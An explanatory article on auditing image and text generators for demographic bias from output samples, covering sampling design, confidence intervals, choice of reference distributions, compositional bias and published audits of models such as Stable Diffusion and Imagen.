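# Auditing image and text generators for bias from samples of their output

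## How a generator is audited from samples of its output

A bias audit of a generator is a statistical study of the pictures or text it produces about people. Auditors give the generator a set of prompts, collect many outputs for each one, and label every output for some feature, such as the perceived gender of the person in a picture. They then compare the share of outputs with each label to the share they would expect from an unbiased generator. An audit can show that a group is missing, appears too often, or repeatedly appears in the same role. Auditors can do this without access to the generator's internals, as long as they can give it the same prompt many times.

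A generator here means a model and the software around it, which together produce an image or a text from a prompt, with different results on each run. The definition includes the software because it can change who appears in the output. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, refers to text-to-image "systems" because safety filters and other processing stages help form the final image, and it is hard to tell which stage produced a skew.

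### How the practice began

Researchers looked for bias in samples of machine-written text before they audited image generators in 2022 and 2023. In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) prompted several image generators for people in 83 professions, used detection software to label gender and skin tone, and measured how far the results departed from an even spread. They knew of no earlier evaluation like it for image generators. OpenAI at first described its own examination of bias in its image generator DALL·E 2 as preliminary, according to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*. Later in 2022, the company changed the system so that prompts that didn't specify race or gender, such as "firefighter", would yield more diverse people. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that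 the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

Comparison with workforce statistics soon became the usual method. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated faces for ten occupations with Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly documented components. Their software classed 99% of the generated software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion with US labour figures. According to a later survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), only 8 of that paper's 43 occupations fell within 5% of the real workforce.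 Also in 2023, Luccioni and colleagues covered 146 professions, and Bloomberg journalists audited 14 jobs.

Today's audits cover text, images and video. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1.5 million invented worker profiles from four language models. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) covers simulated mental health patients, and *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) covers videos of 17 occupations and 7 awards. Researchers still audit image generators, partly because a new version can be worse than the old one. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and found 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1% men, from oldest to newest.

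### One prompt, many possible outputs

Each time an image generator is given the prompt "a photo of a judge", it starts from different random numbers and produces a different picture. The prompt fixes only how probable each possible picture is, and these probabilities together form the prompt's distribution. Auditors try to measure some feature of that distribution, such as the probability that the next picture will show a judge who looks like a man, which we will call the true share. If they see only the outputs, they have to estimate the true share from a sample. *Plausible Patients* describes the 30 outputs it collected for each combination of model and patient group as "repeated draws from one conditional response distribution", which is a good way to think of any output sample.

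One picture of a male judge shows nothing about bias, because a generator whose true share of men is 50% would show a man in half of all first pictures. But the chance that such a generator would show 95 or more men in 100 pictures is about 6 in 10²³, so a balanced generator is not a believable explanation for 95 men. Whether the skew counts as bias depends on what it is compared with. Gupta and Brown give the share of women among US judges as 34%, so a generator that mirrored the profession would show about 66 men in 100, and 95 is far too many by that standard as well.

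A short run of similar pictures can mislead people about a generator's bias. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) opens with a third grader who asks a school's AI platform for "a lawyer" and gets a white man six times in a row. If white men made up exactly half of that generator's lawyers, this would still happen to about one in 64 children who asked for six pictures. In a large school district that would be many children, and people would pass on their stories rather than the others. An auditor avoids this selection by deciding in advance how many pictures to collect and counting all of them.

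Each output can be reasonable while the set as a whole is not. One invented housekeeper who is Hispanic is unremarkable, but van der Linden and colleagues found that nearly all the generated housekeepers were Hispanic, a pattern that shows up only when outputs are counted. They call a model's behaviour "modal" when it keeps returning the most common type and "distributional" when it spreads its outputs across groups. The four models were mostly modal for gender, with one gender dominating each occupation. Smith and colleagues attribute this kind of exaggeration in image generators to training, in which a model learns to approximate the distribution of its training data but often over-represents the most probable type. They cite a case in which women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but about 10% of those in the output.

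### The steps of an audit

In an invented example, the worked audit, auditors give an image generator 100 occupation prompts (such as "a photo of a judge" and "a photo of a plumber"). They collect 100 images for each prompt and label all 10,000 for perceived gender.

1. They state the claim they want to test. This means naming the prompt population (the full set of prompts, with their frequencies, about which they want a conclusion), the attribute (here, perceived gender) and the reference distribution, which might be equal shares of men and women or census figures. They also set a tolerance, the largest departure from the reference that they will accept.
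2. They draw the output sample: they choose 100 prompts from the prompt population and run each one 100 times.
3. They label the images, by eye or with software, and check how often the labels are wrong.
4. They compare the shares with the reference and work out whether chance alone could explain the difference.
5. They search for bias that the main comparison would miss because it is rare or tied to a combination of features.
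6. They write down what they found, in words no stronger than the sample supports. If the sample met the criterion from step 1, the generator has a passed audit.

Published audits follow much the same procedure. Mucher and colleagues filled the template "A person who works as a [occupation]" with 50 occupations, wrote similar templates for surnames and places, and submitted each prompt 100 times. They then used a Google model to label the perceived race of each face and compared each race's share with US census data. They deliberately set no tolerance, so that the schools and agencies using the results could decide what is fair. That choice is defensible, but it yields measurements without a pass or fail. Auditors who want a verdict have to fix the tolerance before they see the data, because afterwards they could pick one that the generator meets.

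The early steps matter as much as the statistics. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists what any inference from a test to real use requires: enough data to separate a signal from noise, test inputs that represent real inputs, and results that hold beyond the particular items in the test. The paper is about attempts to provoke harmful outputs, but these requirements apply equally to bias audits. If users mostly ask for children's book illustrations, auditing 10,000 generated photographs of workers gives a very precise estimate of bias in such photographs, but not in the illustrations.

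### The statistics of a single prompt

Take just the judge prompt from the worked audit, with its 100 images. The auditors count x men among n images, and the proportion x/n is their estimate of the true share p. A second set of 100 images would give a somewhat different proportion. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 images and a true share of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so a perfectly balanced generator will often produce 46 or 55 men. The standard error shrinks as the true share nears 0 or 100%, and at 95% it is about 2.2 points.

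A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated audits, usually 95%. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 9.8 percentage points for an estimate near 50% from 100 images. Gupta and Brown, who generated 100 images per occupation and model, use this margin. In 16 of their 80 combinations of occupation and model, the share of men was within 9.8 points of 50%, and they treat those results as indicative only. For example, 45% of the newest model's teachers were men. The interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so the generator might favour women, slightly favour men, or favour neither.

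The simple formula is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1. Two of the four models in the same study produced 100 male programmers out of 100. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would imply certainty that these models never produce a female programmer. *Unlocking Complex Visual Generation via Closed-Loop Verified Reasoning* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, a corrected version, for such proportions. It gives roughly 96% to 100% for the programmers and 89% to 98% for 95 male judges out of 100.

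Both versions assume that outputs are independent draws from one distribution, which is right for one prompt run 100 times but not for outputs pooled from different prompts. In *Plausible Patients*, applying this assumption to all 28,800 outputs would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small.

Auditors start from a null hypothesis, a specific claim that they will reject only if the data fit it badly. For the judge prompt, it could be "the true share of men is 50%". Suppose they agree to reject it if they count at least 61 men or at most 39. A balanced generator will still sometimes produce such a count, and the auditors will then report a skew that does not exist. The probability of this false alarm is about 3.5%, just below the customary limit of 5%.

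The opposite mistake is to miss a skew that exists. A test's power is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size when that bias is there. If the true share of men is 70%, the same rule detects the skew about 98% of the time. If the share is 60%, or three men for every two women, it does so only 46% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore mean very little if nobody worked out the power. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses power in planning, to work out how many test items it takes to detect a gap of a given size with 80% power.

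### Rare bias and compositional bias

Everything so far concerns one attribute that is common enough to count. Two sorts of bias can escape such a count, for different reasons.

A small audit can miss bias that affects only a small share of prompts or outputs. Suppose that, given the prompt "a person waiting for a bus", an image generator produces one racist caricature per 500 pictures on average. An audit of 100 pictures would have an 82% chance of finding none. A generator can also be biased by rarely depicting some groups of people. Mucher and colleagues submitted 150 prompts 100 times each to Google's Imagen 4 Fast and got only 40 images with skin tones in the darkest part of their scale. *RAIGen* (2026) is a method for finding such rare attributes, which a model has encoded but seldom expresses in normal use.

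Compositional bias is bias in how two or more features occur together, so it cannot be seen by looking at each feature alone. Suppose that the 100 judges include 50 women and 50 men, and also 50 young people and 50 old ones. All the old judges might still be men and all the young ones women, so that none of the 100 is an old woman.

A prompt can also combine the features. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) gives the example of "an assistant wearing a pink hat", where methods that balance the pictures of an assistant can fail once the hat is added. This example is less clear-cut than that of the judges, because the word "pink" is already associated with women, which makes part of the effect predictable. In text, the features might be a request and a nationality, as in the complaints about Google's Gemini behind Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026). Smith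 and colleagues use the term "composition bias" more narrowly, for bias in who does what in a scene, as when a generator responds to "boy feeding woman" with a woman feeding a boy.

Rarity concerns how often something appears and composition concerns which features appear together, but they are easy to confuse because combinations are often uncommon. The skew among the judges is compositional and runs through all 100 pictures. If age and gender were unrelated, about 25 of them would show old women, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a trillion. Auditors can detect this skew in the images they already have, provided that they label both age and gender and count the combinations. The caricature at the bus stop is rare, and if none of the 100 pictures contains one, relabeling them will not reveal it.

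## Choosing what counts as biased, and compared with what

Auditors have to choose what to measure in the outputs and what to compare it with, and either choice can reverse the result. Take a plumber prompt from the worked audit. Its images could show bias in four ways:

- Shares of groups: too few of the plumbers look like women.
- Associations between a group and a role or trait: the men fix pipes while the women smile at the camera.
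- Sameness within a group: the women all have nearly the same face, while the men's faces vary.
- Differences in quality: a request for "a woman plumber" fails more often, or gives a worse picture, than a request for "a man plumber".

The worked audit measures only shares, but a quality audit would also count requests that produce no picture. For example, Smith and colleagues cite a system that refused the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" on content policy grounds. Sameness among outputs gets less attention than shares, although PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, lists "undesired homogeneity" alongside amplified bias and unequal performance.

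Auditors who measure shares must still choose whether to pool the occupations or take them one at a time. If every nurse were a woman and every engineer a man, the pooled share could still be 50%. Of the four generations of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown compared, the newest looks best by pooled share. But when they measured how far each occupation's share of men was from 50%, in either direction, the average distance was 29.1 points for the newest model and 28.9 for the oldest. Much of the newest model's gain came in jobs that women already dominate. In those ten jobs, the share of men fell from 65.5% in the previous model to 45.2%, while in the other ten it fell only from about 96.5% to 95%.

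### Passing on shares and failing on associations

An audit that measures only the share of images showing each gender will find no bias when a user asks for a woman firefighter and gets one. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in such images. They gave four image generators prompts for a man or a woman in each of 20 occupations. Software recognised the requested gender in 97.4% of one generator's images and in all images from the other three, so all four would pass an audit of gender shares.

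The researchers then compared how the generators depicted the men and the women. They made 50 pairs of pictures per occupation, using the same random starting noise within each pair so that only the gender word differed. A model that can describe images answered questions about features of each picture, such as activity, gaze, clothing and objects, and was instructed never to infer gender. The researchers compiled a list of features from these descriptions and fixed it before comparing men with women, so that they couldn't pick features because they happened to differ.

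In all four generators, the men more often did the job and the women more often posed or stood idle. PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work more often in 18 of the 20 occupations. Men also got the tools, such as the hose, the mop and the gavel. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, with average gaps between 1.8 and 9.1 years. The gap in activity was absent from portraits that named no occupation, so it can't be explained just by how these generators depict women in general.

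*The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) describes a related test in which two people share a picture. It used 216 images from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL·E 2, each made from a prompt for one person in a powerful role and one in a junior role. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the man tended to get the powerful role. A picture of one man and one woman has equal shares of each, regardless of which one has the powerful role.

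A measure of association can also mislead if it lets opposite gaps cancel. Chakraborty and colleagues tried Fair Diffusion, an earlier method for steering a generator away from stereotypes, on Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their summary score for the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.02, even though the method had reversed some of the stereotypes rather than removing them. When they added up the occupation-specific part of each feature's gap, ignoring its direction, the total had risen by 29%.

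### One share, opposite verdicts

Suppose that women hold 20% of the jobs in some occupation, and that 35 of the 100 images in the worked audit show women. Whether this is too few or too many depends on the reference distribution:

| Reference | Expected share of women | Verdict on 35% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 50% | 15 points too few |
| Census figures | 20% | 15 points too many |
| Training images, if 25% show women | 25% | Less skewed than the training data |
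| Training images, if 40% show women | 40% | More skewed than the training data |
| Same prompt with another group named | None | The prompt fixes the gender, so auditors compare something else |

More images would not settle the disagreement. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval is already about 26% to 45%, which excludes both 20% and 50%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the generator would fail under either standard, because its share is too high compared with 20% and too low compared with 50%.

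The prompt doesn't determine the standard of comparison either. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) separate tests of fact, about how the world is, from tests of value, about how it should be. They put prompts such as "The woman worked as" in a third category, because these prompts don't indicate which of the two the output should reflect. "A photo of a judge" doesn't indicate this either. Wang and colleagues think such tests are useful for finding places to investigate, but too underspecified to show whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. To judge from such a test whether a model is biased, an auditor has to choose a standard and defend it.

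### Equal shares

The case for equal shares is that a prompt for a judge doesn't specify a gender, so any skew comes from the generator. Auditors need no outside data, and they don't have to treat past exclusion as the norm. They can also detect skews in both directions. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two Stable Diffusion models favoured men, while OpenAI's DALL·E produced more women than men in most of the cases they tested. They suspect this was because OpenAI's system altered the prompts before generating the images.

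The objection is that equal shares can be plainly false. In February 2024, users discovered that Google's Gemini was producing Black Vikings and Asian Nazis, and Google suspended the service. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, took this episode as their starting point and proved that accuracy and evenness conflict. Suppose each question has k possible groups as answers and a model picks the correct one a fraction a of the time. Score the evenness of its answers from 0 (always the same group) to 1 (all groups equally often). Then:

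maximum evenness = −[ (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1)) + a log a ] / log k

With four groups, a model that is right 70% of the time can score at most 0.68 for evenness, and one that is always right scores 0. But the proof applies only to a single set of answers. A generator could be accurate on prompts about statistics and even-handed on others, and Huang and colleagues test each with separate prompts. The conflict between accuracy and evenness is therefore a reason to choose the reference for each prompt rather than to drop equal shares everywhere.

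An auditor who compares output with equal shares must also choose which groups to include. With four racial categories, each group's equal share is 25%. Adding a fifth lowers it to 20%, although the generator has not changed.

### Census figures

A census comparison uses data that others can check, and it suits users who want realistic pictures, but the census categories often don't match the prompt well. Gupta and Brown compared their "cleaner" images with a workforce that was 46% women. That figure is a weighted average of US janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are. The models' cleaners were 8–20% women, which is too low by any of these figures. The results for "scientist" are harder to judge because the reference category, which was 48% women, includes both physicists (about 20%) and psychologists (about 75%). Depending on the model, 1–18%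 of the generated scientists were women. If "scientist" brings to mind a physicist, the model at 18% is within sampling error of the real workforce.

Matching real-world figures can still be a poor goal. Mucher and colleagues point out that only 5% of US lawyers are Black, and ask whether a generator should reproduce that share or show a more equal future. The result also depends on the population an auditor chooses for comparison. One generator they tested produced far more Asian people than expected from the US census, which would be less surprising when compared with world population figures.

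### The proxy audit

Mucher and colleagues' audit is a detailed census comparison that leaves this choice open. Each prompt gives an occupation, a place or a surname instead of mentioning race. In US discrimination law, neutral-looking facts like these that correlate with race are called proxies. The researchers picked 50 of each type, choosing those in which each racial group had its highest representation. They submitted each of the 150 prompts 100 times to three models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs. Every prompt asked for a plain, ID-style portrait of one person, which makes the faces easier to label.

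They compared the racial mix for each prompt with the census by calculating the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is a race's share of the images and Q(x) is its share in the census. The distance is the fraction of images that would have to change race for the two to match. In the example with 35% women instead of 20%, it would be 0.15. The distance can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With 100 images, a generator that exactly matched the US racial mix would still score about 0.06 on average.

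| | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance, all prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| Average skin lightness, people labelled Black (0–100) | 48.0 | 50.1 | 31.5 |

All three models produced too few Black people by the census standard. Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 in about 15,000 images, and it fell short for every prompt where the census share was above 5%, such as "A person from Baltimore". Imagen and Flux Schnell produced too many white people, and Stable Diffusion produced too few. The models did better with surnames that point clearly to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, which all had distances below 0.1. The figures for Hispanic people are the least reliable, because the labelling software and the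 human checkers often disagreed about who looked Hispanic.

The generators rank differently on skin tone. The researchers used software to find the skin in each picture and averaged its lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Stable Diffusion, which was furthest from the census, had the most varied skin tones and the darkest on average. Imagen was among the closest to the census but had the lightest and least varied skin tones. A school that looked only at the first row of the table would pick Flux or Imagen, while one that cared most about the range of skin tones would pick Stable Diffusion.

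The researchers measured how alike the pictures were using networks that turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They defined the homogeneity gap as the average similarity of pictures within a group minus their average similarity to pictures outside it. Pictures of Black people were the most similar to one another in all three models. The gap for Black faces in Flux Schnell was 0.110, although that model's faces were otherwise the most varied. This is suggestive, but the network that compares faces might itself place Black faces closer together. Running the same measure on real photographs would help rule that out.

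Mucher and colleagues left the choice of standard to schools and agencies partly for legal reasons. In 2023 the US Supreme Court called racial balancing, adjusting representation to mirror the surrounding community, "patently unconstitutional". A public institution that required an AI company to meet demographic targets might also be compelling speech. Courts have been more tolerant of rules that require companies to disclose facts. In 2025, for example, a federal court declined to block a Texas rule that makes platforms disclose how their algorithms select content. The researchers also distinguish labelling race to detect discrimination, which regulators have long done in housing and employment, from labelling race to hand out benefits.

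Leaving the standard open protects the auditor more than it protects the school. A public school district that uses the measurements to demand a particular racial mix from its supplier runs into the problem the researchers describe. The measurement isn't entirely neutral either, because, as they acknowledge, the distance assumes a desired distribution, which here is the US census. Still, reporting the figures for each prompt lets readers substitute another reference, which a single pass or fail would not.

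### Training data and the amplification dispute

Comparing outputs with the training data shows only whether the model added to the skew it learned from, which helps developers decide whether to change the data or the model. A match doesn't show that the skew is acceptable, since a model can faithfully copy a very biased dataset. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because it requires access to the training images.

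Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could make it for Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions were public. They covered 62 occupations, with four prompts for each and 500 images per prompt. For each occupation they took G, the percentage of women in the generated images, and T, the percentage in training images whose captions named the occupation:

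amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The share of women among engineers fell from 25% in the training images to 10% in the output, so its distance from 50% grew by 15 points, from 25 to 40. The average increase over all the occupations was 12.57 points.

But unlike the prompts, many of the captions mentioned gender, which people tend to do when it is unexpected. Gender appeared in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics. A search for every caption with the word "mechanic" therefore includes many women whom the model learned to associate with "female mechanic" rather than "mechanic" alone. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% were women, the same as in the output.

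Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer in stages. Average amplification fell to 8.66 points when they dropped captions that mentioned gender, and to 4.35 when they also kept only the captions closest in wording to the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68. That figure understates amplification because many of those captions specify a gender, and the model nearly always generated the gender specified. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

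So most of the apparent amplification came from the comparison, and how much remained depended on the prompt's wording. After both adjustments, amplification across occupations averaged 1.11 points for prompts that began "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those that began "A portrait photo of". But users type short prompts without gender words, so women are still 10% of the engineers they see, whichever comparison an auditor uses.

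Later work has strengthened the evidence linking a model's output to its training data, but has made it harder to claim that the model amplifies bias. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled about 200 million people in a public dataset similar to the one behind Stable Diffusion, then generated images for some 3,700 words for kinds of people. A straight-line fit on the share of women in the training images accounted for about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the output. This shows that the data matter a great deal, but not whether the model amplifies their skews, because a model that doubled every skew would also fit a straight line.

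Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied only the settings used to generate images. The generators they tested start from random noise and remove it in steps, and a setting called guidance controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. In experiments on datasets with a known skew, the same trained model's output was less skewed than its data with few steps or weak guidance, and more skewed with many steps or strong guidance. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so the share of women fell by about three quarters. A claim of amplification therefore needs to state the captions, the prompts and the settings. Roos and colleagues also warn that comparing outputs with workforce statistics, as Bianchi and colleagues did, can't show whether a model amplified the skew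 in its training data or merely copied it.

### The same prompt with another group named

Auditors can do without outside figures by changing the group named in a prompt and comparing the results, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with men and women. This works for both text and images, and it can reveal differences in depiction or quality that don't show up in a count of people.

Comparing a generator's outputs across groups treats every difference as suspect unless the auditors make exceptions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the idea that groups should be treated the same. They object that some differences are correct. For example, the compulsory military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. They also argue that calling a Muslim person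 a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. This is a value judgement, and they want benchmark designers to state such values openly so that others can contest them.

Wang and colleagues tested ten language models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may also do poorly on such questions because they fall back on equal treatment, which is simpler, even when they can recognise the differences. Asking models to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved their results on four benchmarks.

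A practical approach for image audits is to list the acceptable differences before looking at the results. Chakraborty and colleagues excluded hair length, facial hair and cosmetics from their measure of bias, on the grounds that a generator that varies them is doing what the user asked. They included posture, gaze and tools, because a user who puts "woman" in a prompt hasn't asked for someone who has stopped working.

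## Drawing the prompts and the outputs

A sample of outputs can be representative only of a particular set of prompts. Suppose the worked audit should show what users of a certain app get when they ask for a picture of someone at work. The auditors then have to define those requests as their prompt population, draw the 100 prompts so that common requests get their due weight, and use the app's settings.

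The usual statistical formulas assume that the prompts were drawn at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a language model test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and this assumption lets a tester generalise from the score. Auditors who pick prompts by hand can use the same formulas, but their result then applies to "prompts like these", a population that nobody has defined.

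In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,773 social situations, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom. Generating images for all of them would have cost too much, so they drew 960 at random. Their averages therefore generalise to the full list. But they adapted the list from an existing test of language models, so the averages don't show how often users would see the same pattern.

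### Templates, logs and expert lists

Many audits use templates, which are fixed sentences with slots to fill. The template in *EmergencyBias* (2026) has slots for a scene, an emergency and, optionally, a description of the person nearby. Auditors can leave the last slot empty to see whom the generator depicts by default, or fill it to get enough pictures of groups it seldom depicts.

Templates take little effort and make prompts easy to compare, but they leave out nearly all the variety in how people write. Even small changes of wording can change the result, as Seshadri and colleagues found when they compared "A photo of the face of" with "A portrait photo of". A fixed picture style can also hide bias. Chakraborty and colleagues found images of men working and women posing, but the ID-style portraits that Mucher and colleagues requested leave out most of the activity and setting that could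 show such a difference.

Audit prompts that all begin "A photo of" may not match what real users write. In the user study in *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023), less experienced participants wrote short, generic prompts and often omitted the type of image. Some were surprised when "a family dinner" produced the words "family dinner" and no people. An audit that used only "A photo of" prompts would miss this failure.

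Logs of real prompts show how often people request each thing, and weighting the results by those frequencies can change the overall figure a great deal. Suppose women make up 10% of the images for half of the occupations in the worked audit and 50% for the other half. With equal weights, the overall share of women is 30%. If 80% of users' requests are for the first half, women make up 18% of the images users see.

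Logs have gaps too, because they omit people who don't use the product yet and requests that users have stopped making because the system refused them. Many logged prompts don't involve people, or make sense only as part of a longer conversation. Auditors outside the company usually can't get the logs.

Experts can write prompts for situations that templates and logs miss. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, wrote 280 prompts, such as "a living room", for a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds worked on the list so that it wouldn't favour American or Western European ideas of everyday life. It has 20 prompts for each of 14 topics, so politics and leisure have equal weight even if users request one more often. Experts also tend to write prompts for situations where they expect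 bias, which helps them find it but makes the results a poor estimate of how common it is.

### More prompts or more images per prompt

The auditors in the worked audit sample twice: they draw prompts, and then they draw outputs for each prompt. Two pictures of plumbers are more alike than a picture of a plumber and one of a nurse, so the hundredth plumber adds little to what the auditors know about occupations in general. The design effect measures this loss:

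design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt and r is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. For a yes-or-no attribute, r is the variance of the true share across prompts divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall share. For example, r is 0 if every prompt has the same true share of women, and 1 if each prompt produces only women or only men. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of images, each from a separately drawn prompt, that would estimate the overall average equally well.

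If r is 0.2, the worked audit, with 100 images per prompt, has a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so its 10,000 images give about as much precision as 481 independent ones. Drawing 1,000 prompts and generating 10 images for each would reduce the design effect to 2.8, and the same number of images would give about as much precision as 3,571 independent ones. For an overall share near 50%, the 95% margin of error would shrink from 4.5 percentage points to 1.6.

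Generating more images for the same 100 prompts would hardly help. The effective sample size can't exceed 500, the number of prompts divided by r, and even 100,000 images would give an effective size of only 498. The auditors could instead generate 10 images per prompt, a tenth as many, and still have an effective size of 357.

An r of 0.2 is probably too low for occupations. Gupta and Brown's results for the newest version of Stable Diffusion cover ten jobs that women dominate and ten others. The difference in the share of men between the two groups implies an r of about 0.3, even before counting differences within each group. With r = 0.3, the worked audit's effective sample falls to 326.

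Miller reaches the same conclusion by splitting the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. Repeating a question reduces only the second part. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

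Auditors can get the margin right without knowing r by averaging the shares for each prompt and calculating the standard error from how much those shares vary between prompts. Mucher and colleagues report an average distance from the census of 0.310 for Flux Schnell, with a 95% interval from 0.309 to 0.320. Given the standard deviation of 0.174, the interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.34 if the 150 prompts were a random sample. The published interval is therefore far too narrow for a claim about occupations, places and surnames in general. Stable Diffusion still ranks furthest from the census after this correction, but the wider interval would easily cover the tiny gap between Flux Schnell and Imagen.

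With only a handful of prompts, the standard error is only a rough estimate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it proposes a model in which each group has its own success rate.

A reworded prompt isn't independent of the original. If the auditors reach 1,000 prompts by writing ten versions for each of the 100 occupations, the versions of "judge" will tend to produce similar results, and the effective sample may stay close to 481. They should then calculate the standard error from the 100 occupation averages. Miller gives an example from a mathematics test in which each question appears in many languages. Treating the translations of a question as a group raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) similarly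 has 80 prompts for each generator, but they are ten versions of a request for each of eight objects, such as cars and toasters.

### When each prompt needs many images

The argument for using more prompts applies to estimates of the overall average. The precision of a result for the judge prompt alone depends on the number of images of judges, and ten images give a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Auditors also need many images per prompt to see how varied the people are, or to find something the prompt produces only occasionally.

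Small samples also inflate any measure that ignores the direction of a skew, such as the average distance of each occupation from 50% men. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 12 points with 10 images per occupation and 4 points with 100.

Published audits have made this trade-off very differently. Mucher and colleagues list the sizes of ten audits, including their own. A 2023 audit by Jialu Wang and colleagues used the fewest prompts, 8, and a 2024 audit by Zhou and colleagues used the most, 1,016. AlDahoul and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 images for each of 40 prompts. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these sizes, assuming that r is 0.2, the auditors drew the prompts at random, and the shares are near 50%.

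| Audit | Prompts | Images per prompt | Effective images, overall average | 95% margin for one prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jialu Wang and colleagues | 8 | 300 | 39 | 6 points |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 10 | 100 | 48 | 10 points |
| Bloomberg | 14 | 300 | 69 | 6 points |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | 40 | 10,000 | 200 | 1 point |
| Luccioni and colleagues | 146 | 30 | 644 | 18 points |
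| Mucher and colleagues | 150 | 100 | 721 | 10 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,016 | 6 | 3,048 | 40 points |

For estimating an overall average, Zhou and colleagues' 6,096 images are about 15 times as informative as AlDahoul and colleagues' 400,000. But six images per prompt are too few to support a claim about any one occupation. Even if the generator were equally likely to show a man or a woman for every prompt, about 32 of the 1,016 prompts would produce six people of the same gender by chance.

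A sensible compromise is to draw many prompts and generate about ten images for each, but several hundred for each of a few important prompts chosen in advance. The auditors should leave the extra images out of the overall average, or give them less weight, so that the important prompts don't dominate it.

### Seeds, guidance and versions

The same prompt can produce a different mix of people when the settings change. An image generator creates its starting noise from a number called the seed. The same prompt, seed and settings normally give the same picture, so 100 different images need 100 different seeds, chosen before anyone sees the results. When comparing two settings, it helps to use the same set of seeds for both, because less of the difference between the results is then due to chance.

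Text generators have a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable next word. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable word, so a story generator that would otherwise write "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40% would always write "he". Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, unless the tester wants to study the model at that lower temperature.

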